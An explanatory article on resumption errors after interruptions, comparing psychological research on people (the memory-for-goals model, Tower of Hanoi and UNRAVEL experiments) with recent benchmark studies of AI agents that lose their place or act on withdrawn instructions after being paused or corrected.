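# How interrupting an agent mid-task causes resumption errors in humans and machines

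## Interruptions, resumption and the errors to be explained

An interruption is the suspension of an unfinished task with the intention of returning to it. Psychologists have studied interruptions since the 1920s, partly because people who return to a half-finished procedure often skip or repeat a step. In 2025 and 2026, computer scientists began running comparable experiments on AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software.

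Suppose a nurse is preparing an intravenous antibiotic. She has checked the prescription, dissolved the powder and drawn up the dose, but still has to label the syringe and sign the chart when a colleague calls her to another bed. When she returns ten minutes later, she may leave the syringe unlabelled or draw up the dose again. If a doctor has halved the dose in the meantime, she may complete the remaining steps correctly and still give the patient too much.

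Suppose too that a company asks an AI agent to send forty invoices. An employee pauses the agent just after it submits invoice 18 to the mail service, before any confirmation comes back. When it restarts, the agent may send invoice 18 again, or go on to invoice 19 although invoice 18 was never sent. It may also bill the remaining customers at a rate the company withdrew during the pause. These errors look like the nurse's, but they may have very different causes.

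### The timeline of an interruption

*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) sets out the timeline that later experiments on people have used. The work under way is the primary task. An alert, such as a ringing phone or a colleague's call, signals that something else is about to begin. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting activity. It may last only seconds, but a person can use it to reach a convenient stopping point or to memorize her place. The interrupting activity may be more or less important than the primary task. The resumption lag is the time between the end of that activity and the first action on the primary task. For the nurse, it runs from leaving the other patient to doing something to the syringe. Some resumption lag is unavoidable, since switching takes time even between very simple tasks.

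The same timeline fits an agent, with some adjustment. A stop command can arrive without warning, which makes the interruption lag zero unless the surrounding software lets the agent finish its current step. The resumption lag is also less informative for a machine because it depends heavily on how fast the servers respond, so experimenters measure other things. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) counted how many actions an agent needed to reach its goal after a user's message interrupted it. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed how long voice agents kept talking after a user started to interrupt, and found averages between 1.07 and 2.53 seconds.

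### What can go wrong on return

A resumption error is an error that a person or agent makes on returning to a task and would not have made without the interruption. Interruptions make people more likely to skip a required step (an omission) or repeat a completed one (a repetition, which psychologists call perseveration). Both are sequence errors, meaning that the step performed is the wrong one at that point in the procedure.

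A stale action follows an instruction or assumption that has since been replaced. It differs from a sequence error because every step can be in the proper order. A nurse who correctly prepares yesterday's dose after the prescription has changed has made no sequence error, and someone checking her work against the old prescription would find nothing wrong.

To resume correctly, a person or an agent needs to know what was wanted, what has been done, and what comes next. Trafton and colleagues put the last two as questions people ask themselves, "Now what was I doing?" and "Now what was I about to do?" Someone who can answer the first question and knows the procedure can often work out the answer to the second. This fails if the last action is in doubt, as with invoice 18, if the steps have no fixed order, or if the aim has changed. An agent with a perfect record of eighteen sent invoices but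 an outdated rate will send the nineteenth at the wrong rate.

Tests by He and colleagues at Tencent show that a voice agent can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. They gave five commercial systems requests that required software tools, and a simulated user interrupted while the tools were running or while the agent was reading out the results. After a pause, Gemini 3.8 Live resumed its report in 90% of cases but lost its place, and 43% of the items it should have delivered never reached the user. When the user withdrew one of five requests, GPT Live 1.0 reported all four remaining results in 90% of cases but left out the withdrawn one in only 40%. It had kept good track of the outstanding work but was still acting on a withdrawn request, which is a stale action.

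### Pauses, diversions and corrections

Interruptions also differ in what happens before the task resumes. In a pause, nothing happens in between, as when the employee stops the invoice agent over lunch and then restarts it. In a diversion, the person or agent does other work, as when the nurse attends to a second patient or the agent has to look up a customer's query. In a correction, the task itself changes. An interruption meant to change the task is a corrective interrupt, and anyone supervising an agent that has begun to do the wrong thing will need one.

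These interruptions make unequal demands on the agent. A pause leaves the task unchanged, provided the circumstances around it have not changed in the meantime. A diversion also leaves the task unchanged, but it adds material that can compete with the task or be confused with it. A correction cancels part of what was wanted and can also cast doubt on work already done. For example, seventeen customers may already have an invoice at the old rate, and somebody has to decide whether to reissue those invoices.

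An agent that reliably resumes after one kind of interruption may not do so after another. He and colleagues interrupted the same twenty spoken reports in two ways, by asking the agent to pause and by asking it a follow-up question. On average, the five agents resumed 74% of the time after the pause and 49% after the question, although their standing instructions told them to resume in both cases. The agents always answered the question but often did not return to the report. The researchers suggest that a request to pause makes it clearer that the user wants the rest, which is plausible, though they did not test it. The agents also varied widely, from GPT Live 1.0, which resumed after 100% of pauses and 90% of questions, to GPT Realtime 2, which resumed after 5% and 0%. Each of these figures is based on twenty conversations.

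Zou and colleagues, who studied agents navigating websites, divided corrections into additions, which supply a new requirement, revisions, which replace a mistaken one, and retractions, which remove one. Additions can leave most of the existing plan usable, but revisions usually don't.

### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with software called a harness. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or a reply.

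In the invoice case, the loop would start with the harness giving the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model produces a tool call, structured text that amounts to "send invoice 18 to this address". The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text, for instance that the mail service accepted the message. The model then receives the longer text and produces the next call. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message to the user instead of another call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that one request can set off many such rounds. Whenever the user writes again, the harness includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new prompt.

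The model's context is the text it can read when it chooses its next step. The context has a maximum length, which engineers count in tokens, or fragments of words. Long tasks outgrow this limit, and the harness may then use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version so that the agent can continue. Shortening the history can be useful even before it reaches the limit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in a guide to managing context that a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the context grows.

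An agent also has side effects, which are the changes it makes outside its context. OpenAI notes that a programming agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than the closing message that reports on it. Payments and sent invoices are also side effects, and they are harder to reverse.

To resume after a stop, an agent needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from which the harness can restart it. The copy can be very simple. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, one agent's harness saved the whole conversation to a file after each turn. On resumption, it rebuilt the messages from the file and gave them to the model as its starting point. This restores the context but does not undo or redo the agent's earlier actions, so whoever designs the restart has to decide how to treat effects that have already happened. *Resume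 Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compared five widely used agent frameworks and found that they handle these effects differently.

### A paused model does not forget with time

While the nurse is at the other bed, her memory of the antibiotic becomes harder to retrieve. A paused model does not forget in this way, because it does no work between calls and its next step depends on its fixed parameters and the text in its context. If the harness returns the same text after a minute or a month, the model starts from the same place. The length of a pause therefore cannot by itself explain a machine's resumption error.

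The text may be incomplete when the agent resumes. Compaction can drop a detail that mattered, and restarts can fail. *ResearchGym* reports that the command-line version of Codex sometimes began a new conversation after an internal failure, without reporting an error. Even when all the text is there, it may be so long, or so full of other work, that the model picks out the wrong part. A diversion can contribute to this problem because it adds text, whereas a pause adds almost none.

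In other cases the record is complete but wrong. When a user interrupts a voice agent, some of the audio it has transmitted may not have played yet. He and colleagues point out that an agent that treats everything it has transmitted as heard will skip information the user never received. Invoice 18 is a similar case, because the context shows the request but only the mail service has the outcome. The harness can also repeat a step without any mistake by the model, if it restarts from a checkpoint saved before the step's side effect.

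Time still matters indirectly, because prices change and colleagues edit files during a long pause while the agent's saved context stays the same. A nurse returning to a task may notice a new prescription on the bench, but an agent will learn of a change only if someone adds it to the context or a tool call retrieves it.

### Why a matched control is needed

An error after an interruption is weak evidence that the interruption caused it, because nurses also leave syringes unlabelled when nobody interrupts them, and agents also fail at uninterrupted tasks. If a ward found one syringe in fifty unlabelled after undisturbed work and one in forty after an interruption, most of the errors in the second group would have happened anyway. Measuring the effect of an interruption therefore requires a matched control, which is the same task run without the interruption.

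Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, built such a control for programming agents. They divided each of 200 tasks into a series of requests and compared two versions of a session. In one, the agent received the requests consecutively (A1, A2, A3) and was then asked to submit the work. In the other, requests from four other unfinished tasks were inserted between them (A1, B1, C1, D1, E1, A2 and so on) before the agent submitted task A. Each task had its own copy of the code, so the other work could not overwrite it. Across seven agents, the share of tasks solved was on average 11.5 percentage points lower with switching. Task A's requests, their order and the hidden tests used to judge the result were the same in both versions, so the task's difficulty cannot account for that gap. However, the switched sessions were also longer, and the comparison does not separate the effect of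 leaving and returning to a task from the effect of a fuller context.

He and colleagues also ran a baseline, in which the five agents sometimes omitted results even though the request never changed. They reported all the results in 80% of baseline cases on average, compared with 74% for all the remaining results after a user withdrew a request. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a withdrawal leaves four results to report and the baseline has five. A change of priority keeps the number at five, and there the rate fell to 68%. The pauses and follow-up questions have no uninterrupted baseline, so Gemini may have left out some of the items missing from its resumed reports even without an interruption. The contrast between pause and question still stands.

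A correction needs a different control, because removing the interruption also removes the information it carried. In the baseline that Zou and colleagues used, the agent received only the initial request but was scored against the updated goal. Most models almost never succeeded on revisions, because they were pursuing the wrong goal. Zou and colleagues therefore treat this baseline as a lower bound, and it measures how much the update helped. To measure how much worse an agent does when a correction arrives halfway through, one would compare it with an agent that had the corrected request from the start.

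### Early research on unfinished tasks

The experimental study of interruption began with two students of Kurt Lewin, a psychologist who held that an intention creates an inner tension that lasts until the person fulfils it. Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones, and Maria Ovsiankina reported in 1928 that people tended to resume interrupted tasks without prompting. Zeigarnik's finding became more famous but has held up less well. *Interruption, recall and resumption*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Ghibellini and Meier, pooled 38 publications on memory and found that people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one, which is no advantage; the same measure gives 1.61 for Zeigarnik's own data. Across 21 publications on resumption, people returned to interrupted tasks about 67% of the time. Ghibellini and Meier treat that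 figure as indicative because the studies measured resumption in very different ways and lack a common baseline, but most of them found the tendency. The urge to return may not require remembering the task. In a 1969 study, some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia, resumed a puzzle they could not recall, although boredom during a twenty-minute wait might explain it. Both effects concern the task as a whole, so a nurse with a strong urge to return to the antibiotic can still resume at the wrong step. Later theorists replaced Lewin's tension with activation, the readiness of a memory for retrieval at a given moment, which made it possible to predict when a person will lose her place.

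## The memory-for-goals model of how a suspended task is recalled

Altmann and Trafton set out the memory-for-goals model, an influential theory based on activation, in *Memory for goals* (2002). They use "goal" to mean a mental representation of an intention, which can be as broad as treating a patient or as narrow as labelling a syringe. Their main claim is that people store goals the same way as other memories. Goals therefore fade with disuse, compete with one another, and are easier to recall when something in view is associated with them.

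### The goal stack and its problems

In earlier theories, goals have their own memory store, called the goal stack. A stack is an ordered pile with the newest item on top, and many computer programs use one to track unfinished operations. In these theories, a person who sets one goal aside for another places the new goal on top of the old one. When she completes the new goal, it comes off the stack and the old goal is on top again, unchanged. The nurse returning from the second patient would remember to label the syringe, however long she had been away.

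Altmann and Trafton argue that the goal stack began as a convenience for researchers studying how people break a problem into parts, who assumed that the postponed parts stayed available and left the question of memory for later. Other psychologists then treated the assumption as an established fact. The assumption fits some evidence badly. People do not reliably start with the newest goal when a task lets them choose the order, and they forget certain kinds of goal more than others. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, whose simulation framework ACT-R included a goal stack, also had doubts about its perfect memory. Altmann and Trafton built their model in ACT-R but switched off the stack and used the framework's ordinary memory.

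### Interference, strengthening and priming

The memory-for-goals model replaces the goal stack with a single rule. When a person consults her memory for what to do, she retrieves the goal that is most active at that moment, and that goal directs her behaviour. Activation fluctuates at random, so she sometimes retrieves a goal that is slightly weaker on average.

Old goals fade gradually, and the ones left over from earlier work act as distractors. Altmann and Trafton define the interference level as the expected activation of the strongest distractor. A goal is more likely to come to mind than any distractor if its activation is above this level, but not if it is below.

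A new goal's activation has to rise above the interference level before the goal can direct behavior. Altmann and Trafton call this process strengthening. The person rapidly retrieves the goal many times, which feels like concentrating on it, and each retrieval adds to its activation. Once she turns to the work, she retrieves the goal less often and its activation declines. This decline is useful because a goal that stayed strong after she achieved it could make her repeat the action.

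A suspended goal is also at a disadvantage because the person has strengthened newer goals in the meantime, and these remain in memory when she returns. According to the model, only priming can bring the old goal back. Priming is the extra activation a memory receives when the person attends to something associated with it, such as a half-prepared syringe.

### The equations and a worked example

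Altmann and Trafton write the activation of a goal, before any priming, as

m = ln(n/√T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved (or "sampled") the goal since forming it, T is the goal's age, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because T is under a square root, a goal four times as old needs only twice as many samples to be equally active.

The interference level is

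I = ln(n) − ln(t)/2 − s·ln(1/(2s) − 1)

Here n is the number of samples that each old goal received, t is the interval between one new goal and the next, and s measures the random noise in activation. The formula comes from combining the activations of an infinite series of earlier goals with ages t, 2t, 3t and so on. It works only if s is below 0.5, since otherwise the combined interference would be infinite. The interference level rises when goals arrive more often or when the person strengthens each one more.

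Suppose a new goal arises every seven seconds, roughly the rate Altmann and Trafton estimated for people solving a puzzle. Their model allows one sample every 100 milliseconds, so if time is counted in 100-millisecond cycles, t is 70. They set s to 0.3. If the person spends one second strengthening each goal, n is 10.

At the end of that second the new goal is ten cycles old, and its activation peaks at ln(10/√10), or 1.15. This is well above the interference level, which is 2.30 − 2.12 + 0.12, or 0.30. If she then stops sampling the goal, its activation falls below the interference level when T reaches about 55 cycles, about 5.5 seconds after she formed the goal.

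Suppose she samples this one goal 20 times instead of 10 and treats the others as before. The interference level stays at 0.30, but the goal sinks to it only after about 22 seconds. Doubling the samples quadruples the time, again because of the square root.

She gains nothing of the kind by doubling the effort for every goal. The new goal is then stronger at any given age, but the old goals are stronger by the same amount, and the crossing comes after 5.5 seconds as before. Her memory at the peak gets worse. Strengthening takes time, during which the new goal is already ageing, so its peak rises by less than the interference level does. The equations give these values for goals that arrive every seven seconds:

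| Strengthening of every goal | Peak activation | Interference level | Lead at the peak | Time until activation reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.80 | −0.39 | 1.20 | 2.5 seconds |
| 1 second | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 10 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 22.5 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 90 seconds |

A smaller lead makes random noise more likely to lift an old goal above the current one. That alone would favour strengthening each goal as briefly as possible, but ACT-R also has a retrieval threshold, set here at zero, below which a person cannot retrieve a memory. After half a second of strengthening, a goal falls to the threshold in 2.5 seconds, so the person loses track of what they were doing well before the next goal arrives. Altmann and Trafton conclude that one to two seconds of strengthening per goal is about right at this pace.

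These figures depend on several simplifications. The formula for the interference level assumes that goals arrive at regular intervals and that the person strengthens them all equally. It also holds the level constant as the current goal ages, although the older goals would keep fading too. The activation equation treats samples as evenly spread over a goal's life, but strengthening concentrates them at the start. Neither equation includes priming. The 5.5-second figure therefore illustrates how the quantities interact and does not predict the timing of any real task. Trafton and colleagues add that the simplified activation equation seems to work for up to a few tens of seconds, and the nurse's ten-minute absence is far longer than that.

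### Why a cue must be present before and after the interruption

A retrieval cue can prime a goal only if the person has already associated the two. In ACT-R, that association forms when she retrieves the goal with the cue in mind. She must therefore notice the cue before she suspends the task and again when she returns.

Suppose the nurse looks at the unlabelled syringe and thinks about labelling it just as her colleague calls. If the syringe is still on the tray when she comes back, seeing it can revive her intention. If someone has tidied it away, she still associates it with labelling but has no cue to remind her. If a colleague puts a red sticker on the tray while she is away, she may see it, but she has never associated it with labelling. A written note might tell her what to do, but she would be following a new instruction rather than recalling her old goal.

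A good cue is also hard to overlook and associated with few other goals. A tray that the nurse uses for every injection would remind her of many past steps, and of no one step more than the others.

Cues can also be internal. In a well-practised procedure, finishing one step brings the next to mind. This fails when the correct next step differs each time, and the person then depends on visible cues.

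### The Tower of Hanoi test

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first clear away the smaller ones, and each of those moves may require others. The player must therefore postpone one goal after another and return to each later, with five to ten seconds of other thinking in between.

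The data came from an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, who gave people problems with four and five disks and varied the starting positions so that nobody could memorize a solution. Players took 9.7 seconds over the first move of a four-disk problem and between two and three seconds over most later moves. In the simulation, the long pauses occur when the player plans a series of goals and strengthens each one. The disks serve as cues because the player looks at a disk when planning its move, and a later move uncovers that disk again just when the player needs the goal.

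Altmann and Trafton fitted the simulation to the timing of error-free solutions. It then accounted for 99% of the variation in move times on four-disk problems and 95% on five-disk problems. When they disabled its ability to retrieve old goals, it had to plan again from the beginning. The five-disk figure fell to 52%, which shows that the fit depended heavily on memory for goals.

The timing data do not distinguish the model from the goal stack, because a simulation with a perfect stack fitted them equally well. Mistakes are more informative, so Altmann and Trafton kept all the settings from the timing data and used the memory-for-goals simulation to predict how many moves people would make, including wrong ones. It predicted 17.7 moves for four disks and 50.6 for five, and people took 19.2 and 53.5. The stack simulation always takes the minimum of 15 and 31 moves because it never retrieves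 the wrong goal.

This is good evidence against a perfect stack, although it rests on two averages. It is weaker evidence about cues, because the simulation shows only that the disks would be enough to serve as reminders. Altmann and Trafton had no direct evidence that players used them that way. The players also suspended goals as part of solving the puzzle, and nobody interrupted them. Later experiments studied actual interruptions.

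### Warnings and altered cues

If people strengthen a goal and associate it with cues before they leave it, a few seconds' warning should help them resume faster. Trafton and colleagues tested this with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, whose primary task was to equip and fuel simulated tanks for a series of attacks. Ten times in each of three 20-minute sessions, the computer switched them to classifying approaching aircraft and missile sites as hostile or neutral for about half a minute. Before each switch, eight participants saw a flashing pair of eyes and then had eight seconds when they could look at the tank task but not continue it. The other nine had no warning.

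All the participants spoke their thoughts aloud, which gave the researchers a record of any preparation. Those with a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, and those without for 3.1, although nobody had told either group to prepare. Of the remarks that counted as preparation, 62% concerned what to do on return and 38% the state of the task at the moment of interruption. Of the same remarks, 79% referred to something visible on the screen.

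The warned group resumed faster in the first session, even after the researchers subtracted each person's usual time between actions. In the second and third sessions, the groups did not reliably differ, because the people without warnings had improved. The eight seconds of notice saved about four seconds at first and less later. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small lasting advantage, but it shows that people can adapt to abrupt interruptions within an hour.

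Hodgetts and Jones, in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006), tried shorter periods of notice and manipulated the cues directly. They used the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player rearranges five coloured disks of equal size to match a picture. Students planned a six-move solution and began to carry it out. On some problems, a brief mood questionnaire replaced the puzzle after the third move, and the researchers measured how long students took to make their next move after completing the questionnaire.

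In an experiment with 24 students, the fourth move took an average of 3.50 seconds without an interruption and 6.65 seconds when a questionnaire immediately covered the puzzle. When the puzzle froze for two seconds before the questionnaire covered it, the move took 4.81 seconds. Leaving the puzzle visible beside the questionnaire gave almost the same result, 4.91 seconds, so the benefit seems to come from seeing the puzzle briefly at the start of the interruption, not throughout it. The freeze came without warning, whereas in a pilot study a change in the screen's background colour had signalled the interruption. That signal made performance worse, apparently because it drew attention away from the puzzle.

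In an experiment with 26 students, they then rearranged the colours of the disks while the students were away from the puzzle. They did this in both the puzzle and the target picture, so the correct moves stayed the same. The next move took 5.69 seconds, compared with 4.83 when nothing had changed. In a further experiment, changing the colour of the pegs, which plays no part in the solution, made no difference. The loss of relevant cues therefore slowed people down, not just the surprise of an altered screen.

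The most direct test of the model combined both manipulations, with 40 students and a three-second freeze. The freeze made resumption faster only when the disks kept their colours. This is expected if people use the time to associate their next move with particular disks, because the association is useless once the disks look different. However, some of the delay may occur because students who see unexpected colours check the target picture again before moving. Hodgetts and Jones acknowledge that they could not separate this from slower retrieval.

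### The length and difficulty of the interruption

The activation equation implies that longer interruptions should make a goal harder to retrieve, but some early studies found no such effect. In a well-known 1989 experiment, Tony Gillie and Donald Broadbent found that neither 30 seconds nor nearly three minutes of simple arithmetic harmed performance afterwards. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis suggested two reasons in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008). Activation falls steeply at first and slowly later, so most of the loss may already have occurred by 30 seconds. The earlier studies also used broad measures such as total time on task, which can hide a delay of a second or less in the first action after the interruption.

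They therefore measured the resumption lag after much shorter interruptions. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the screen switched to a task in which they followed a moving target with the mouse. In the first experiment, 12 students took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first action after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between actions in uninterrupted work. The lag grew as the interruptions lengthened from 3 to 8 to 13 seconds.

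A second experiment, also with 12 students, extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. Monk and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, in which the time to resume rises from about 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption to 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58 seconds. Half of that increase came between 3 and 13 seconds, and the curve began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. The curve fits the six averages very closely, but they all come from interruptions of less than a minute and cannot show what happens after a ten-minute interruption.

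Hodgetts and Jones found a similar effect of interruption length in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (2006). Twenty students took about 4.9 seconds to make the next move after a 6-second interruption and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one. Telling them beforehand how long the interruption would last did not affect the time they spent before leaving the puzzle or the time they needed on return. This counts against an early version of the model in which people strengthen a goal more when they expect a longer interruption.

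The difficulty of an interruption also affects how quickly people resume. In another of their experiments, every interruption lasted nine seconds and only its content varied. Students took 1.99 seconds to make their next move without an interruption, 2.84 after a blank screen, 5.17 after simple sums and 6.80 after one hard sum. If forgetting depended only on elapsed time, the delays after all three interruptions would have been equal.

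One explanation is that easy interruptions let people rehearse, or keep bringing the suspended goal to mind. Monk and colleagues tested this with 36 students in three groups. One group saw a blank screen, another followed the moving target, and a third listened to letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The average resumption lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively. Each extra second of interruption added about 39 milliseconds to the lag in the letter group and about 11 in the blank-screen group. This is consistent with rehearsal slowing forgetting without stopping it.

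Hodgetts and Jones, by contrast, doubted that people had rehearsed at all during their blank-screen interruption, because it still delayed the next move by almost a second. A simulation by Salvucci, Monk and Trafton, in *A Process-Model Account of Task Interruption and Resumption*, may reconcile the two results. It compared several assumptions about when people rehearse. Continuous rehearsal removed the effect of interruption length, and three quick retrievals before the interruption made the effect too large. Brief rehearsal at the start of the interruption produced lags close to those that Monk and colleagues had measured. People may therefore rehearse briefly and then stop, even when they have nothing else to do.

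The same simulation suggests that memory accounts for only part of the resumption lag. It produced a difference of 400 to 500 milliseconds between the blank-screen and moving-target conditions, much of it because people had to finish a hand movement and shift their eyes back to the other side of the screen. Some of the extra delay after a harder interruption may therefore be unrelated to the suspended goal.

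### Rival explanations

One alternative explanation is that interruptions disrupt work because switching between any two tasks does, even with nothing to remember. In *Forgetting during interruptions*, Piątkowski, Beaman and colleagues (2024) mention the argument that an interruption is a special case of task switching, which Hirsch and colleagues (2023) discuss at greater length. Hodgetts and Jones tested this explanation by giving 24 students simple or hard sums either in the middle of a puzzle or between puzzles. Both require a switch, but only an interruption in the middle of a puzzle requires the student to remember a goal. Hard sums delayed the next move more than simple sums did in the middle of a puzzle, but not reliably so between puzzles. The effect of difficulty therefore seems to depend on having something to remember. However, planning a new puzzle takes much longer than resuming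 an old one, so a small delay from switching could have gone undetected.

A subtler version of the argument is that people keep both tasks ready during short interruptions and give up on doing so during longer ones. Monk and colleagues reply that this burden should have slowed their students between interruptions, but the students worked faster then than in uninterrupted sessions. The strategy should also produce a sudden rise in the resumption lag at the interruption length where people abandon it, but the measured lags rose smoothly.

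Researchers also dispute the role of time in forgetting. Critics of decay argue that memories become hard to retrieve because other memories interfere, and that a longer interruption allows more interference. Monk and colleagues respond by citing an earlier experiment in which people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent, even though each interruption should have added more old goals to interfere. But they explain this result by proposing that frequent interruptions encouraged people to rehearse, so it does not isolate decay. The memory-for-goals model includes both decay and interference, as its equations show.

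The content of an interruption can matter as well as its length. Piątkowski and colleagues interrupted people working through a repeating series of seven steps, each with its own letter. Participants made fewer errors on return when the interrupting task used the letter of the step they had just completed than when it used a random letter from the series. The researchers had expected the letter to help people rehearse their place, but the benefit did not seem to depend on remembering that particular step. Decay alone cannot explain this result, and rehearsal may not fully explain it.

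Inhibition is a more direct challenge to the model. On this account, people who change tasks actively suppress the goal they are leaving so that it does not interfere with the new one, and they must overcome that suppression when they return. The main evidence is from task switching. Ulrich Mayr and Steven Keele reported in 2000 that people find it harder to return to a task they left very recently. The memory-for-goals model predicts the reverse, because a recent goal has had less time to decay. Altmann and Trafton call the finding puzzling and do not explain it, though they note that the goal stack does not explain it either.

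A longer interruption should make resumption easier if suppression of the suspended goal wears off with time, but harder if the goal decays. In the experiments on length, people resumed more slowly after longer interruptions, which favours decay for interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. Suppression could still contribute to the delay that appears even after the shortest interruptions. The experiments measured only the total delay, so they cannot separate suppression from the other effects of switching tasks.

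Finally, people may reconstruct the next step from the work in front of them instead of recalling the suspended goal. In 2001, John Anderson and Scott Douglass gave reconstruction a smaller role. They argued that people normally retrieve a suspended goal but rarely prepare for suspending it, because they can usually reconstruct it if they forget. The students in the Tower of London experiments do not seem to have started again from scratch, since they needed about 20 seconds to plan a solution and only a few seconds to resume one. In the experiments with sums, Hodgetts and Jones also hid the target picture once the students had finished planning, so the students could not work out the remaining moves from the screen.

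Later versions of the model use both recall and reconstruction. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, simulated people who had to break off from memorizing a list of words whenever a particular word appeared. To resume, the simulated person first tries to retrieve a memory of the list they were working on. If that fails, they reconstruct the situation and try again. Outside the laboratory, reconstruction works better when the earlier steps have left visible traces. For example, a nurse can see from a full syringe that she has drawn up the dose, but nothing on the bench shows whether she has checked the prescription.

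## Laboratory measurements of skipped and repeated steps

Most of the experiments described so far measured how long people took to resume. Errors are harder to study because people seldom make them in a procedure they know well. To collect enough errors to analyse, the psychologists Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) had each participant make 50 cups of coffee. The error rate reached only 4%, even when they timed the interruptions to be most disruptive.

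### The UNRAVEL task

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) introduced a task that produces errors much faster. The participant performs seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL, then starts again at U. Each step is a choice between two answers about a letter and a digit on a screen. The letter is A, B, U or X, and the digit is 1, 2, 8 or 9. One character is underlined or in italics, one is red or yellow, and one sits above or below a box that contains the other. The computer chooses these features at random for every step.

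The table gives the question for each step and the two keys that answer it. The last column shows the correct key for a screen with a red, underlined 9 inside the box and a plain B below it.

| Step | Question | Keys | Correct key for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Is a character underlined or in italics? | u or i | u |
| N | Is the letter near to or far from the start of the alphabet? | n or f | n |
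| R | Is a character red or yellow? | r or y | r |
| A | Is a character above or below the box? | a or b | b |
| V | Is the letter a vowel or a consonant? | v or c | c |
| E | Is the digit even or odd? | e or o | o |
| L | Is the digit less or more than five? | l or m | m |

Participants can answer any of the seven questions on any screen, and nothing on the screen shows which one comes next. They must remember their place in the sequence, but they can use the word to recall the order. A wrong step therefore suggests that a participant has lost their place rather than forgotten the procedure.

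All fourteen keys are different, so a single keypress shows both which step the person thought she was on and how she judged the characters. If she has just finished N and sees the example screen, the correct key is r. If she presses y, she is on the right step but has misjudged the colour, which the researchers call a nonsequence error. If she presses b, she has skipped R and answered the A question, and if she presses n, she has repeated N. The researchers scored each step against the one the person had just performed. Someone who performs U, R and A therefore makes only one sequence error, at R, because A correctly follows R.

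Interruptions came every six steps on average. To make their timing unpredictable, the computer set the number of steps between them to three plus a random number that averaged about three. At each interruption, the letter and digit disappeared, and the participant had to copy a short string of characters into a box. Once she copied it correctly and pressed Return, the next UNRAVEL screen appeared.

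The participants were 300 students in three groups of 100, with each group copying either four letters, four digits or two letters. The letters came from the fourteen answer keys, which made it difficult for students to mark their place by resting a finger on a key. After 16 guided practice steps, each student completed four blocks of about 66 steps, with ten interruptions per block. A sheet listing the questions stayed beside the computer. Between blocks, the researchers asked students who had scored above 90% to go faster and those below 70% to be more accurate. This probably raised the error rates, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute percentages.

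### The effect of a few seconds away

The students who copied four characters were away from the task for an average of 4.4 seconds. They made sequence errors on 5.8% of the first steps after an interruption, compared with 1.8% of the next four steps. Those who copied two letters were away for 2.8 seconds, and their rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. In both groups, the error rate returned to its usual level by the second step.

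If students would otherwise have lost their place as often as they did on later steps, the interruptions caused about two-thirds of the first-step errors in the longer condition and just over half in the shorter one. The later steps are a reasonable but imperfect control, because they came from the same sessions and all the students expected interruptions.

Nonsequence errors did not increase after interruptions. Students judged a colour or a digit as accurately as before, so the interruptions seem to have disturbed their memory of their place but not their general concentration. The difficulty of a step also made little difference to how often they lost their place. The N question took longer and produced more misjudgements than the R question, but the two had similar rates of sequence errors.

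Copying two letters took no longer than an ordinary UNRAVEL step, which averaged 2.77 seconds. The same amount of time passes between uninterrupted steps, so decay over time cannot explain the extra errors by itself. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step primes the next, and that even a brief interruption cuts off this priming by drawing attention elsewhere. However, in a later series, which Altmann and Hambrick (2016) summarize in *Procedural error and task interruption*, the length of interruptions, from 2.7 to 30 seconds, did affect sequence errors, though not nonsequence errors. Piątkowski and colleagues cite the same series as evidence that longer interruptions cause more sequence errors.

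Other experiments with this task address the argument that interruptions disrupt people only by making them switch tasks. Each UNRAVEL step requires a switch to a new kind of judgement, even without an interruption. In *Set-Shifting and Place-Keeping as Separable Control Processes*, Cooper, Byde and colleagues (2018) varied both the pause between steps and the length of the interruptions. The pauses had their usual effects on switching and the interruptions on keeping one's place, but in three experiments the two sets of effects did not influence each other. This suggests that keeping one's place is a separate process from preparing for a new judgement.

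### How far from the right step people land

Most sequence errors in the 2014 experiments were off by one step. After an interruption, students repeated the step they had just performed more often than they skipped one, whereas skipping was more common in uninterrupted work. The difference after interruptions was statistically reliable for students who copied four characters, but not for those who copied two.

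According to approximate figures from Cooper and colleagues, omissions rose from 1.0% of steps to 1.5% after brief interruptions, and repetitions rose from less than 0.5% to almost 3.0%, so most of the additional errors were repetitions. Larger jumps are harder to classify because the task is a cycle of seven steps. A student who goes back three steps too far lands on the same step as one who goes four too far forward.

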